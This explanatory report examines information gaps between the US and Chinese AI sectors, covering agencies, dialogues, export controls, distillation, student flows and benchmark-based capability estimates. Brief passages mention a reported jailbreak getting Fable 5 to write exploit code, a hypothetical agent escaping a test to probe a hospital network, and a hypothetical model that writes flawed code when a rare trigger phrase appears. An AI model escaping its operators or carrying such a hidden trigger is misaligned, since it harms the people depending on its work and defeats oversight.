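# Information gaps between China and the United States in AI, and how talks and shared infrastructure could narrow them

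## The two AI sectors and what each knows about the other

Most of the world's leading artificial intelligence comes from the United States and China. Companies in both countries build large models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text, images and code and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. The two governments compete over the technology and have also begun to discuss its dangers. Both activities depend on what each side knows about the other, and that knowledge is uneven. Researchers in China can read most of what American laboratories publish but cannot look inside their best models, while researchers in the United States can download a Chinese model and may still have little idea how many chips its maker uses. Research on these information gaps covers their causes and the efforts to narrow them through talks,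 warning lines for accidents, joint testing, and the code and conferences that both countries use. It also covers why a government or company may leave a gap open.

### Companies, agencies and research bodies

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Their leading products are mostly closed models, which run on computers the company controls and answer requests sent by customers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and examine. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), with the researchers Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. Open releases are often incomplete, since a company may publish the parameters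 but not the training data. Both countries have companies working close to the frontier, the highest level of general capability that AI models have reached at a given time. The size of the American lead is disputed, and Edelman has heard estimates of three, six and eighteen months.

No single agency in Washington is in charge of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 study of both governments, describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand the models have little power over them and the officials with power cannot test them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, has the most testing expertise. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, but it cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency,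 which gathers signals intelligence, and the White House's cyber office both want a large say. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear proliferation risks in a classified setting since April 2024. Commerce also administers export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad. The Treasury handles talks with China because they grew out of the trade negotiations that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads.

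The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and data, is the closest thing China has to an AI gatekeeper. Developers of large language models must undergo security assessments, and the Administration decides through its filing and registration system which generative AI services may open to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and data centres. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others. The security ministries and the People's Liberation Army follow AI through their own channels. American negotiators may therefore face people who cannot speak for the most important institutions. The *China x AI Reference list* (2025), a reading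 guide by volunteers with a background in China studies, similarly warns outsiders to treat any claim that "China does X" with caution, because even the party-state consists of bodies with different aims.

A small group of research organisations connects the two systems. The China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. Several members test models, but the association itself does not, so it is not a full counterpart to CAISI. The Beijing academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it, so joint work with it would be awkward. Asia Society considers Concordia AI the most active go-between for the two countries' safety researchers. Concordia wrote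 a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai laboratory in 2025. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed statements on red lines with Western colleagues.

Universities in the two countries have wider and older ties. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counted 9,660 AI papers with authors from both countries in 2021, five times the number in 2010 and nearly three times the figure for the United States and Britain, the next most productive pair. The count was slightly below its 2019 peak. The two governments have much less contact. Asia Society found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's safety community, even at international meetings that both attended.

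### Four things one side may not know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side knows something that matters to both and the other side does not. The seller of a used car, for example, may know that the gearbox slips on cold mornings, while the buyer does not. Cautious buyers therefore offer less for any used car, so owners of sound cars lose too. The buyer also knows something the seller does not, which is the highest price she would pay. Verification means checking that another party's statement or promise is true without relying on its word, as the buyer does when she has a mechanic inspect the car.

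Many Chinese AI developers read papers in English, but few Westerners could read papers in Chinese. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, one host likened this imbalance to a one-way mirror. That was some years ago, when Ding was a doctoral student translating Chinese writing on AI for his ChinAI newsletter. The comparison was fair for published research, but it is misleading for the relationship as a whole, because which side knows more depends on the subject.

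| What a side may not know | Chinese observers of the American side | American observers of the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| What its models can do | Can read most papers and published test scores; cannot inspect the leading closed models | Can download and test open-weight models; cannot see what companies keep in-house |
| What resources it has | Can follow company spending and announced data centres; cannot easily tell which projects will be finished | Can find state plans and some budgets; know little about the computing power behind a given model |
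| What it intends | Have a large public record of officials and companies contradicting one another | Have plans, speeches and regulations, with little of the argument that led to them |
| What has gone wrong | See accidents that companies or officials disclose; do not see classified findings | See what officials and companies choose to announce; do not see warnings that go up to the leadership |

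The capability gap gives the Americans a limited advantage. They can run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines for as long as they like and try tests its developers never thought of. However, parameters are hard to interpret, and an open release gives American evaluators no information about the next model, which may already be running inside the company. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment needs access to the system being assessed, but officials in Washington can easily take that as a bid for sensitive technology. In 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, fearing that adversaries would find ways around its safeguards.

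Secrecy is also growing on the American side, for reasons that have some merit. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to submit their most capable models up to thirty days before release to be tested for cyber capabilities. The benchmark is classified because a published threshold could reveal what the government knows about attacking and defending networks. Asia Society notes that in the same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, which had been a source for readers in China and elsewhere, while agencies put the order into effect.

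Resources here means chiefly compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models, along with money and people. American spending is hard to hide. Chan cites estimates of a trillion dollars or more for data centres and computing equipment in 2027. Edelman cautions that companies have announced far more projects than they are on course to complete, so a Chinese analyst who added up the press releases would overestimate the total. Chinese spending is harder to estimate. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* attributes part of the difficulty of comparing the two countries to an "opaque information environment". One of China's sixteen national science "mega-projects" is for AI. Outsiders put the budget of each at about 50 billion yuan, but no official figure is known, according to the *China x AI Reference list*. Central budgets would also leave out the local and provincial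 governments, which by Ding's account provide more than half of public spending on science and technology. Counting chips inside China would miss the computing power that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips in those data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

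*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that the two governments exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on the capabilities of models that companies have not yet released. Each government could then judge whether the other was nearing something dangerous, and the exchange would prepare for later verification. However, military planners could also use the list of locations.

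A government's intentions are harder to observe than its hardware, and they may not be settled. American politicians commonly describe a race with China to build the most powerful AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is far from clear that such a race exists, since China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices but care less than the American laboratories do about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any mental task a person can. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that policy deliberation in Beijing is opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messages and successive versions of rules.

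Chinese observers, by contrast, have too much material. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a cabinet in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent has taken a harder line. Bessent has since played down the difference. Supporters of cooperation between American laboratories and their government present it as a safety measure, but it can strengthen the impression in Beijing that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state.

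The incident gap concerns what each side knows in the first hours of an emergency. If an AI agent in an American or Chinese laboratory slipped out of a test and started probing a hospital network in the other country, its operators might quickly recognize a loss of control, meaning that the system was acting against their wishes and they could not readily stop it. The hospital's defenders would see an intrusion from a rival power. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warn that where the major powers already distrust each other, an AI-enabled cyber incident could easily be mistaken for deliberate escalation. Asia Society expects threat assessments from China's Cyberspace Administration to reach the country's top leadership fast, but that route does not extend to Washington.

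This section treats China and the United States as single observers for convenience, but knowledge varies within each country. The small teams that build a frontier model know the most about it. CAISI's testers know part of what those teams know, and a Treasury negotiator may know much less than either. An information gap between the two governments can therefore come partly from a gap within one of them, because officials cannot pass on what their own country's companies have not told them.

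### Talks and shared infrastructure

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official meetings between governments, whose representatives can make commitments. The first on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side with support from the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Chinese officials seemed to treat the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, while the Americans seemed to treat it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official contacts modest. Later in 2024, the two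 presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. They can suggest an idea and later disown it, which makes these talks both attractive and limited. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, bring together scholars, former officials and researchers who do not speak for their governments. Participants can be frank about technical worries because nobody will mistake their views for policy, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. Another paper from Tsinghua CISS describes Track 2's role as keeping communication going and building a consensus among experts that may later support official talks.

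Shared infrastructure is the code, models, datasets, tests, repositories, conferences, standards and research facilities that people in both countries use. It can spread knowledge without anyone having to meet. For example, an American start-up might run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Edelman says companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about such models but will use them anyway, at about 5 per cent of the price of American ones. Each such use teaches someone in the United States a little about Chinese engineering without either government arranging it. Countries also compete over common tools. Ding quotes a saying from Chinese industry that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make platforms and first-tier companies make standards, and he reports that some Chinese policymakers believe others shut their country out of writing the rules of the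 internet.

The information gap became urgent in 2026 because AI models improved faster than contacts between the two governments. In the spring Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and alarm about it in both capitals led American officials to explore reviving the idea of an emergency channel, according to the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Incidents involving frontier systems were multiplying, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. Summits in May, September and November then produced a bilateral dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and an agreement to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning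 of serious events involving an AI system. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using it or what the governments would tell each other. In November President Trump said that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would be.

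## Where the information gaps come from

Some information gaps exist because a company or government keeps information secret. Others persist because the information, though published years ago, is in a language that few people on the other side read. Translation can help with the second kind of gap but not the first, and negotiators waste time if they ask for documents that are already on a ministry's website. Several of the causes are deliberate policies, adopted for security or commercial reasons by people who either accepted that foreigners would know less or wanted that result.

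### Language and attention

In April 2019, on the technology site TechNode, Ding described the imbalance between Chinese and English readers. He said Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western stories within a day or two, such as new results from OpenAI and DeepMind and an opinion article by the Stanford scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this to a crowded Chinese technology press, in which specialist outlets such as Leiphone and Jiqizhixin were outgrowing their Western counterparts.

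This cause affects mainly the American side, and for years it led Americans to overestimate China. Ding recalled headlines about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Meanwhile, an essay by the investment writer Li Guofei, available to anyone who read Chinese, drew on interviews with Tencent insiders to report that the company's algorithms had only a vague picture of its users. Departments treated customer data as their own property, and the group that ran advertising on WeChat could not see the WeChat team's data.

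Ding's low estimate of Chinese capabilities reflects the time when he made it, but inattention can also lead Americans to underestimate Chinese AI. DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese model makers in May 2024 and published a detailed paper on its V3 model that December. American investors became alarmed only in late January 2025. The paper was in English, so language had little to do with the delay.

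The old speed difference still seems to exist. On 16 November 2026 the Institute of International Education (IIE) in New York published its annual count of foreign students in the United States. By the next afternoon, Beijing time, the news portal 凤凰网 had published *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), a full summary that included remarks from the institute's press briefing. *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), on the business site 虎嗅网, compared the new figures with those from the previous ten years. This is weak evidence about AI news, because it is one case and the subject matters to many Chinese families.

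Machine translation now lets an official in Washington turn a Chinese ministry notice into serviceable English in seconds. She still has to know that the notice exists, which of the many notices that month matters, and who in the ministry lost the argument over it. The language gap is therefore shrinking quickly, but how much each side notices and understands still depends on how many people it pays to read.

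Translation also loses meaning in official texts, where word choice matters. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". A sentence about AI *anquan* may concern a system escaping its operators' control, hackers stealing data, or politically unwelcome content, but a translation program has to pick an English word. Its output will not show that a phrase is an established Communist Party term, or that the same ministry used a stronger phrase a year earlier.

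Official English translations are unreliable substitutes for the Chinese originals. Sabine Mokry's 2022 study compared Chinese foreign policy statements with the government's English translations, and the differences sometimes matter. An American who quotes only the English text may be relying on wording that Chinese officials have not read. It is better to start from the Chinese text and treat any discrepancy as information about what the government wanted each audience to hear.

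Chinese readers face a newer problem of the same kind. The Trump administration has begun to write "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence". VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains the usage to its readers. Translated literally into Chinese, the phrase means a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, so a Chinese reader could mistake a rule about ordinary data-centre chips for evidence that the United States was building such a machine.

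### Closed databases and blocked websites

The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is China's main academic database. In spring 2023 it told universities abroad that it would suspend their access to parts of its collection from 1 April, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. It cited Chinese rules on sending data overseas. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing's wider tightening of access to information was partly a reaction to American think tanks, which had used open Chinese sources to write about sensitive subjects such as the military's purchases of AI chips.

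If that account is right, analysts can cause a public source to be closed by making good use of it. Beijing's worry is understandable, because procurement notices can show foreign readers which military units are buying what. But the closure also hid much that was harmless. Doctoral dissertations, for example, often describe a laboratory's equipment and failed experiments, which journal articles tend to leave out.

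Chinese internet controls block Google, YouTube, X and many other services. Specialists get around the blocks with VPNs, foreign colleagues and the press translations that Ding described, so the controls limit the general public more than a researcher at Tsinghua. Access from abroad is also restricted, and some Chinese government websites do not load for foreign visitors. Since 2023, closed Chinese sources have become a larger obstacle for Americans, which partly offsets what they have gained from machine translation.

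### What companies keep to themselves

In 2020 OpenAI disclosed the number of parameters in GPT-3 and the mix of text used to train it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Other leading American labs have also begun to disclose less. Chinese observers therefore lack these details, as do American academics and, where no agreement covers the matter, American officials.

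Chinese laboratories are more open about their models than about their chips. DeepSeek did publish chip figures for V3, but analysts have since argued over what they leave out. Some Chinese companies also don't release all of their models. Alibaba, for example, has not released the parameters of several of its largest Qwen models.

When a company announces a model but publishes nothing about it, outsiders may exaggerate its importance. In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding gave the example of Wu Dao 2.0, a large model that many Western commentators took as a sign of Chinese strength. Its makers released no paper and offered no public access, and soon nobody mentioned it. He also pointed out that even a full paper may not be enough. Training a model on human feedback looks simple in a paper, but he suspected that doing it well took practical engineering knowledge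 that is hard to learn by reading.

Stock-market disclosure is a useful exception. On 18 November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that new American chip rules set "everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. A day later Alibaba reported quarterly capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan, up 60 per cent, and warned that the rules could affect its data centres abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* carried both statements in English. Analysts should allow for Lau's interests, since an industry-wide delay reflects less badly on Tencent. Unlisted companies do not have to hold investor calls.

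### Access bans

Using a model is a good way to learn about it, and American companies have made this harder for people in China. OpenAI had never offered its services there, and in July 2024 it began blocking connections from the country to its API. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its services, wherever they operate. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT. Chinese researchers can still reach American models through resellers or friends overseas, but they cannot be sure that a reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

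The US government went further in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the order, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced its end.

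The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave other models the same tasks and that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. If so, the order denied Chinese engineers little that they could not get at home. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reported that government testers rated its safeguards highly.

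The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a return to the earlier situation, apart from a promise of closer work with the White House. The order had limited effect on companies in China, which Anthropic already excluded, but a greater effect on foreigners elsewhere, including Chinese researchers at American universities and firms.

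It matters more as a precedent. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Companies that build on such models now have to consider whether a query from a foreign employee or an automated system might count as an export.

During the affair, Anthropic defended its product by publicly explaining how it tunes the filters that screen requests, why it blocks many harmless ones, and how it ranks jailbreaks by severity. Chinese developers could read all of this. But the settlement gives American officials earlier access to new models and an advance look at the company's misuse reports. The US government will probably learn more about American models, and people in Beijing will see little of what it learns.

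### Export controls as a reason to hide chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model on restricted chips and published how many it used would give American investigators a lead on its suppliers and put its own future supply at risk. A company with only lawful chips may also prefer not to publish the number, since a large one makes tighter rules more likely. Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which gives them another reason not to discuss their American ones.

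For several years Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad quite openly, mostly in Southeast Asia, because the rules on shipping chips did not directly cover renting them. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of that year and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

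The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved against this on 16 November 2026 with a rule that sets a threshold in "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's calculation speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million points. VOA puts that at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, whereas frontier laboratories train on many thousands. The VOA figure works out at about 36,000 points per chip.

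To make evasion harder, the rule adds together data centres that share work, covers access through a middleman and traces ownership up to the ultimate parent. It also applies to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, ninety days from 19 November, to get a licence.

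The US Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips requires suppliers to keep records of who their customers are and who owns them. If a data-centre client withholds that information, the supplier is treated as knowing of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed listing the parties, products and quantities.

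Commerce will collect a lot of new data on overseas computing, particularly in Southeast Asia. But a Chinese company that used to discuss its foreign leases freely now has reason to hide its ownership behind a local partner, or to split its work among unconnected sites below the threshold. Lau spoke openly on his November call about leasing capacity outside China, and an executive in his position may be more careful next year. The public and independent researchers, who will not see the government's records, could end up knowing less than before.

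Concealment is harder to prove than the motive for it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. Business Standard reported the claim without confirming it. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the companies lied. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Blackwell chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, which suggests that restricted hardware does get past the controls.

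The Commerce Department argues that a ban on shipping chips achieves little if the same customer can rent them in another country, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole. Neither argument depends on the rule's effect on transparency. The Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and breaking understandings between the two governments.

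The rule was due to take effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which was awkward for anyone hoping for more openness. Restrictions on AI chips remained unresolved at that meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Treasury had also helped direct the drafting of the rule. If its negotiators one day ask Chinese companies to disclose their computing power, those companies will want to know who else in Washington would see the answer.

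### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Laboratories often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The evidence came from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. DeepSeek's researchers have denied deliberately training their R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but accept that the web pages they collected may have included text from other AI systems.

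American companies have responded by showing less of their models' reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps are valuable to anyone copying the models. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of them since it introduced its o1 model in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Google later made a similar change to Gemini. OpenAI's decision came before its accusation against DeepSeek, so the dispute with Chinese companies reinforced an existing practice.

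A company that has spent billions on a model can fairly object when a rival learns from it for the price of a subscription. But safety researchers use the hidden reasoning steps to look for signs that a model is misleading its users, and researchers outside the companies lose that evidence in both the United States and China. Companies are increasingly keeping information secret for this reason, and tighter checks on accounts will also make it harder for honest Chinese researchers to examine American models.

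### Students, researchers and travel

Much practical knowledge spreads only when people move. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns by the time of Ding's 2019 article, and more than 500 of them were working at large Chinese technology companies. These former interns knew how an American company ran its research, and people at Microsoft knew them. Students also carry knowledge between the two countries, on a larger scale, but the main flow of students is shrinking.

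The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at about 373,000 in the 2019–20 academic year and has fallen every year since. In 2025–26 it was 254,458, according to IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). The table combines the yearly changes from Hindustan Times' *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop* with 虎嗅网's comparison to the peak.

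| Chinese students in the United States | 2025–26 | Change in one year | Change from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including graduates in work training | 254,458 | −4.3% | −31.7% |
| Graduate students | 114,043 | −5.1% | −16.8% |
| Undergraduates | 74,594 | −5.5% | −49.9% |

For AI, the decline is milder than the headline figure. Enrolment of graduate students, who do most of the research, has held up much better than that of undergraduates. The share of Chinese students in mathematics and computing has risen to 23.3 per cent, about 59,000 people, while the share in business has fallen. Across all nationalities, the number of doctoral students grew by 3 per cent. But autumn 2026 looks worse. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* describes a preliminary survey of 809 colleges in which new foreign enrolments and graduate numbers both fell by 15 per cent.

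American visa policy is part of the reason. The State Department stopped student visa interviews in May 2025 and later resumed them with closer screening of applicants' social media, according to UA.News' *Number of new international students in the US falls by 18%*. In July 2026 the administration announced a four-year limit on student stays, but a federal court blocked it in September before it took effect. The old rules remain in place while the case continues.

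The government's October proposal on work after graduation could matter more for AI. The Optional Practical Training programme lets foreign graduates work in their field, for up to three years in science and engineering, and 61,545 Chinese graduates were using it in 2025–26. Colleges would have to pay 70,000 dollars for each student's first application and another 30,000 for an extension, 凤凰网 reports. Many colleges say they could not afford it. If the fee goes through, more Chinese engineers would go home without having worked at an American company. Chinese employers would miss out on that experience, and American laboratories would lose colleagues who can read a Chinese technical paper and guess what its authors left out.

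Far fewer Americans have gone to China. Earlier editions of the IIE's count recorded more than 11,000 studying there for credit in 2018–19 and fewer than 500 in 2022–23. Pandemic border closures account for much of that drop, so it overstates the lasting damage. Still, a person who spends two years in Beijing may read Chinese AI policy for the next thirty, so the American government will be short of people with that experience for a long time.

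Chinese restrictions on travel are harder to document, partly because they can be private warnings rather than published rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose secrets. Other reports described DeepSeek collecting some employees' passports. These accounts relied on unnamed sources, but they suggest that Beijing, like Washington, now regards its best AI engineers partly as a security risk.

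### Tracing a gap to its cause

An analyst who wants to know why a particular gap exists can work through it in this order.

1. Write the gap as a question that a named kind of person could answer. "What does China think about loss of control?" has no such person. "Have senior Chinese computer scientists argued against building human-level AI?" does.
2. Search for a public answer in the other language, with help from someone who knows the institutions. If one turns up, the cause was attention, and the remedy is to pay for more reading. Ding found that Zhou Zhihua, who leads a major laboratory at Nanjing University, had argued in a Chinese computing society's publication that researchers should stay away from human-level AI. No diplomat had to ask.
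3. If a document exists but will not open, find out who closed it and to whom. A library in a third country or a co-author in China may have a lawful copy. Analysts should keep copies of what they can still open.
4. If nobody has published the answer, check whether anyone has it. Anthropic could not tell in June which of its users were foreign, and a data centre may not know who ultimately owns its tenant. No amount of trust between governments will produce a number that nobody has recorded.
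5. If someone does know, ask what they would lose by telling, and to whom. A company that fears a rival may talk to a neutral tester under a confidentiality agreement. One that fears a foreign regulator needs an assurance about how that regulator will use the answer. An official who fears his own superiors can speak only when they permit it, which makes it a matter for official talks.

A Chinese company knows how many chips it used to develop a new model, for example, but neither its paper nor the Chinese press gives the number, so translation will not help. The company is also unlikely to tell an American researcher who asks, because disclosure could expose its suppliers to American penalties. Washington could offer not to use the figure for enforcement, but the Commerce Department would find that promise hard to make while it is looking for smuggled chips. Until one side changes its position,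 American analysts will have to estimate the number from outside the company.

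## Estimating the other side's models and computing power

Outsiders who cannot get figures from an AI rival have to estimate them, and they usually want to know how capable its models are and how much compute it has. A careful analyst first runs the model, if it is open-weight. The analyst then compares it with others on tests its maker did not choose, counts chips and data centres, and checks whether the company's published training details are consistent with the other evidence. Finally, the analyst states the range of error, which newspapers and ministers often leave out when they repeat the estimate.

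### Running the model and choosing the tests

In April 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud. A model can look much weaker than it is when run with the wrong settings, so the testers used the settings DeepSeek recommends. They also repeated a science exam from DeepSeek's own report and got the same result, which made a mistake in their setup unlikely (CAISI, 2026).

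They then had to choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. A developer can choose to publish the scores that make its model look good, and questions that have circulated for years may be in the training data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI argued for government tests that no model has seen before. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before it had results. DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its model on two of them: a set of abstract puzzles and PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language.

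| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 (public) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Software repairs (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

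V4 is close to the American models in the first three rows and far behind in the others. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known tests, or the model may be weaker at the kind of long and unfamiliar tasks in the private tests. The scores are consistent with either explanation or both.

CAISI combined the results using a method borrowed from school examinations. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

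CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The two estimates therefore differ by about six months because of the choice of tests.

Capability tests also miss some kinds of behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For example, a model could write sound code in every test but flawed code when a request contains some rare phrase, and its average score would not reveal this.

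### Counting hardware and checking training claims

Analysts estimate hardware from procurement notices, company accounts, customs data and satellite pictures of data centres. A site's electricity supply sets an upper limit on how many chips it can run. If each advanced chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run roughly 50,000 to 70,000 of them. However, the building may be half empty, and one company may own the chips while another uses them.

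Published training details provide a separate check. The usual unit is the GPU hour, one chip working for one hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a paper for governments, includes a table of what various developers have disclosed. MiniMax reported using 512 H800 chips for three weeks in one stage of training its M1 model. That is 512 × 24 × 21, or 258,048 GPU hours, which matches the table. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the table lists 2,016 chips but no training time, so readers cannot calculate the total GPU hours from it.

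### The DeepSeek cost dispute

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the American export rules of October 2022. The cost calculation goes like this:

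1. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, so the main training run took 14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU hours. On 2,048 chips that is about 54 days.
2. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000.
3. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of two dollars per GPU hour, which gives 5,576,000 dollars.

The two-dollar price is an assumption, and the estimated cost changes in proportion to it. At 1.50 dollars, the same training would cost 4.2 million dollars, and at three dollars it would cost 8.4 million.

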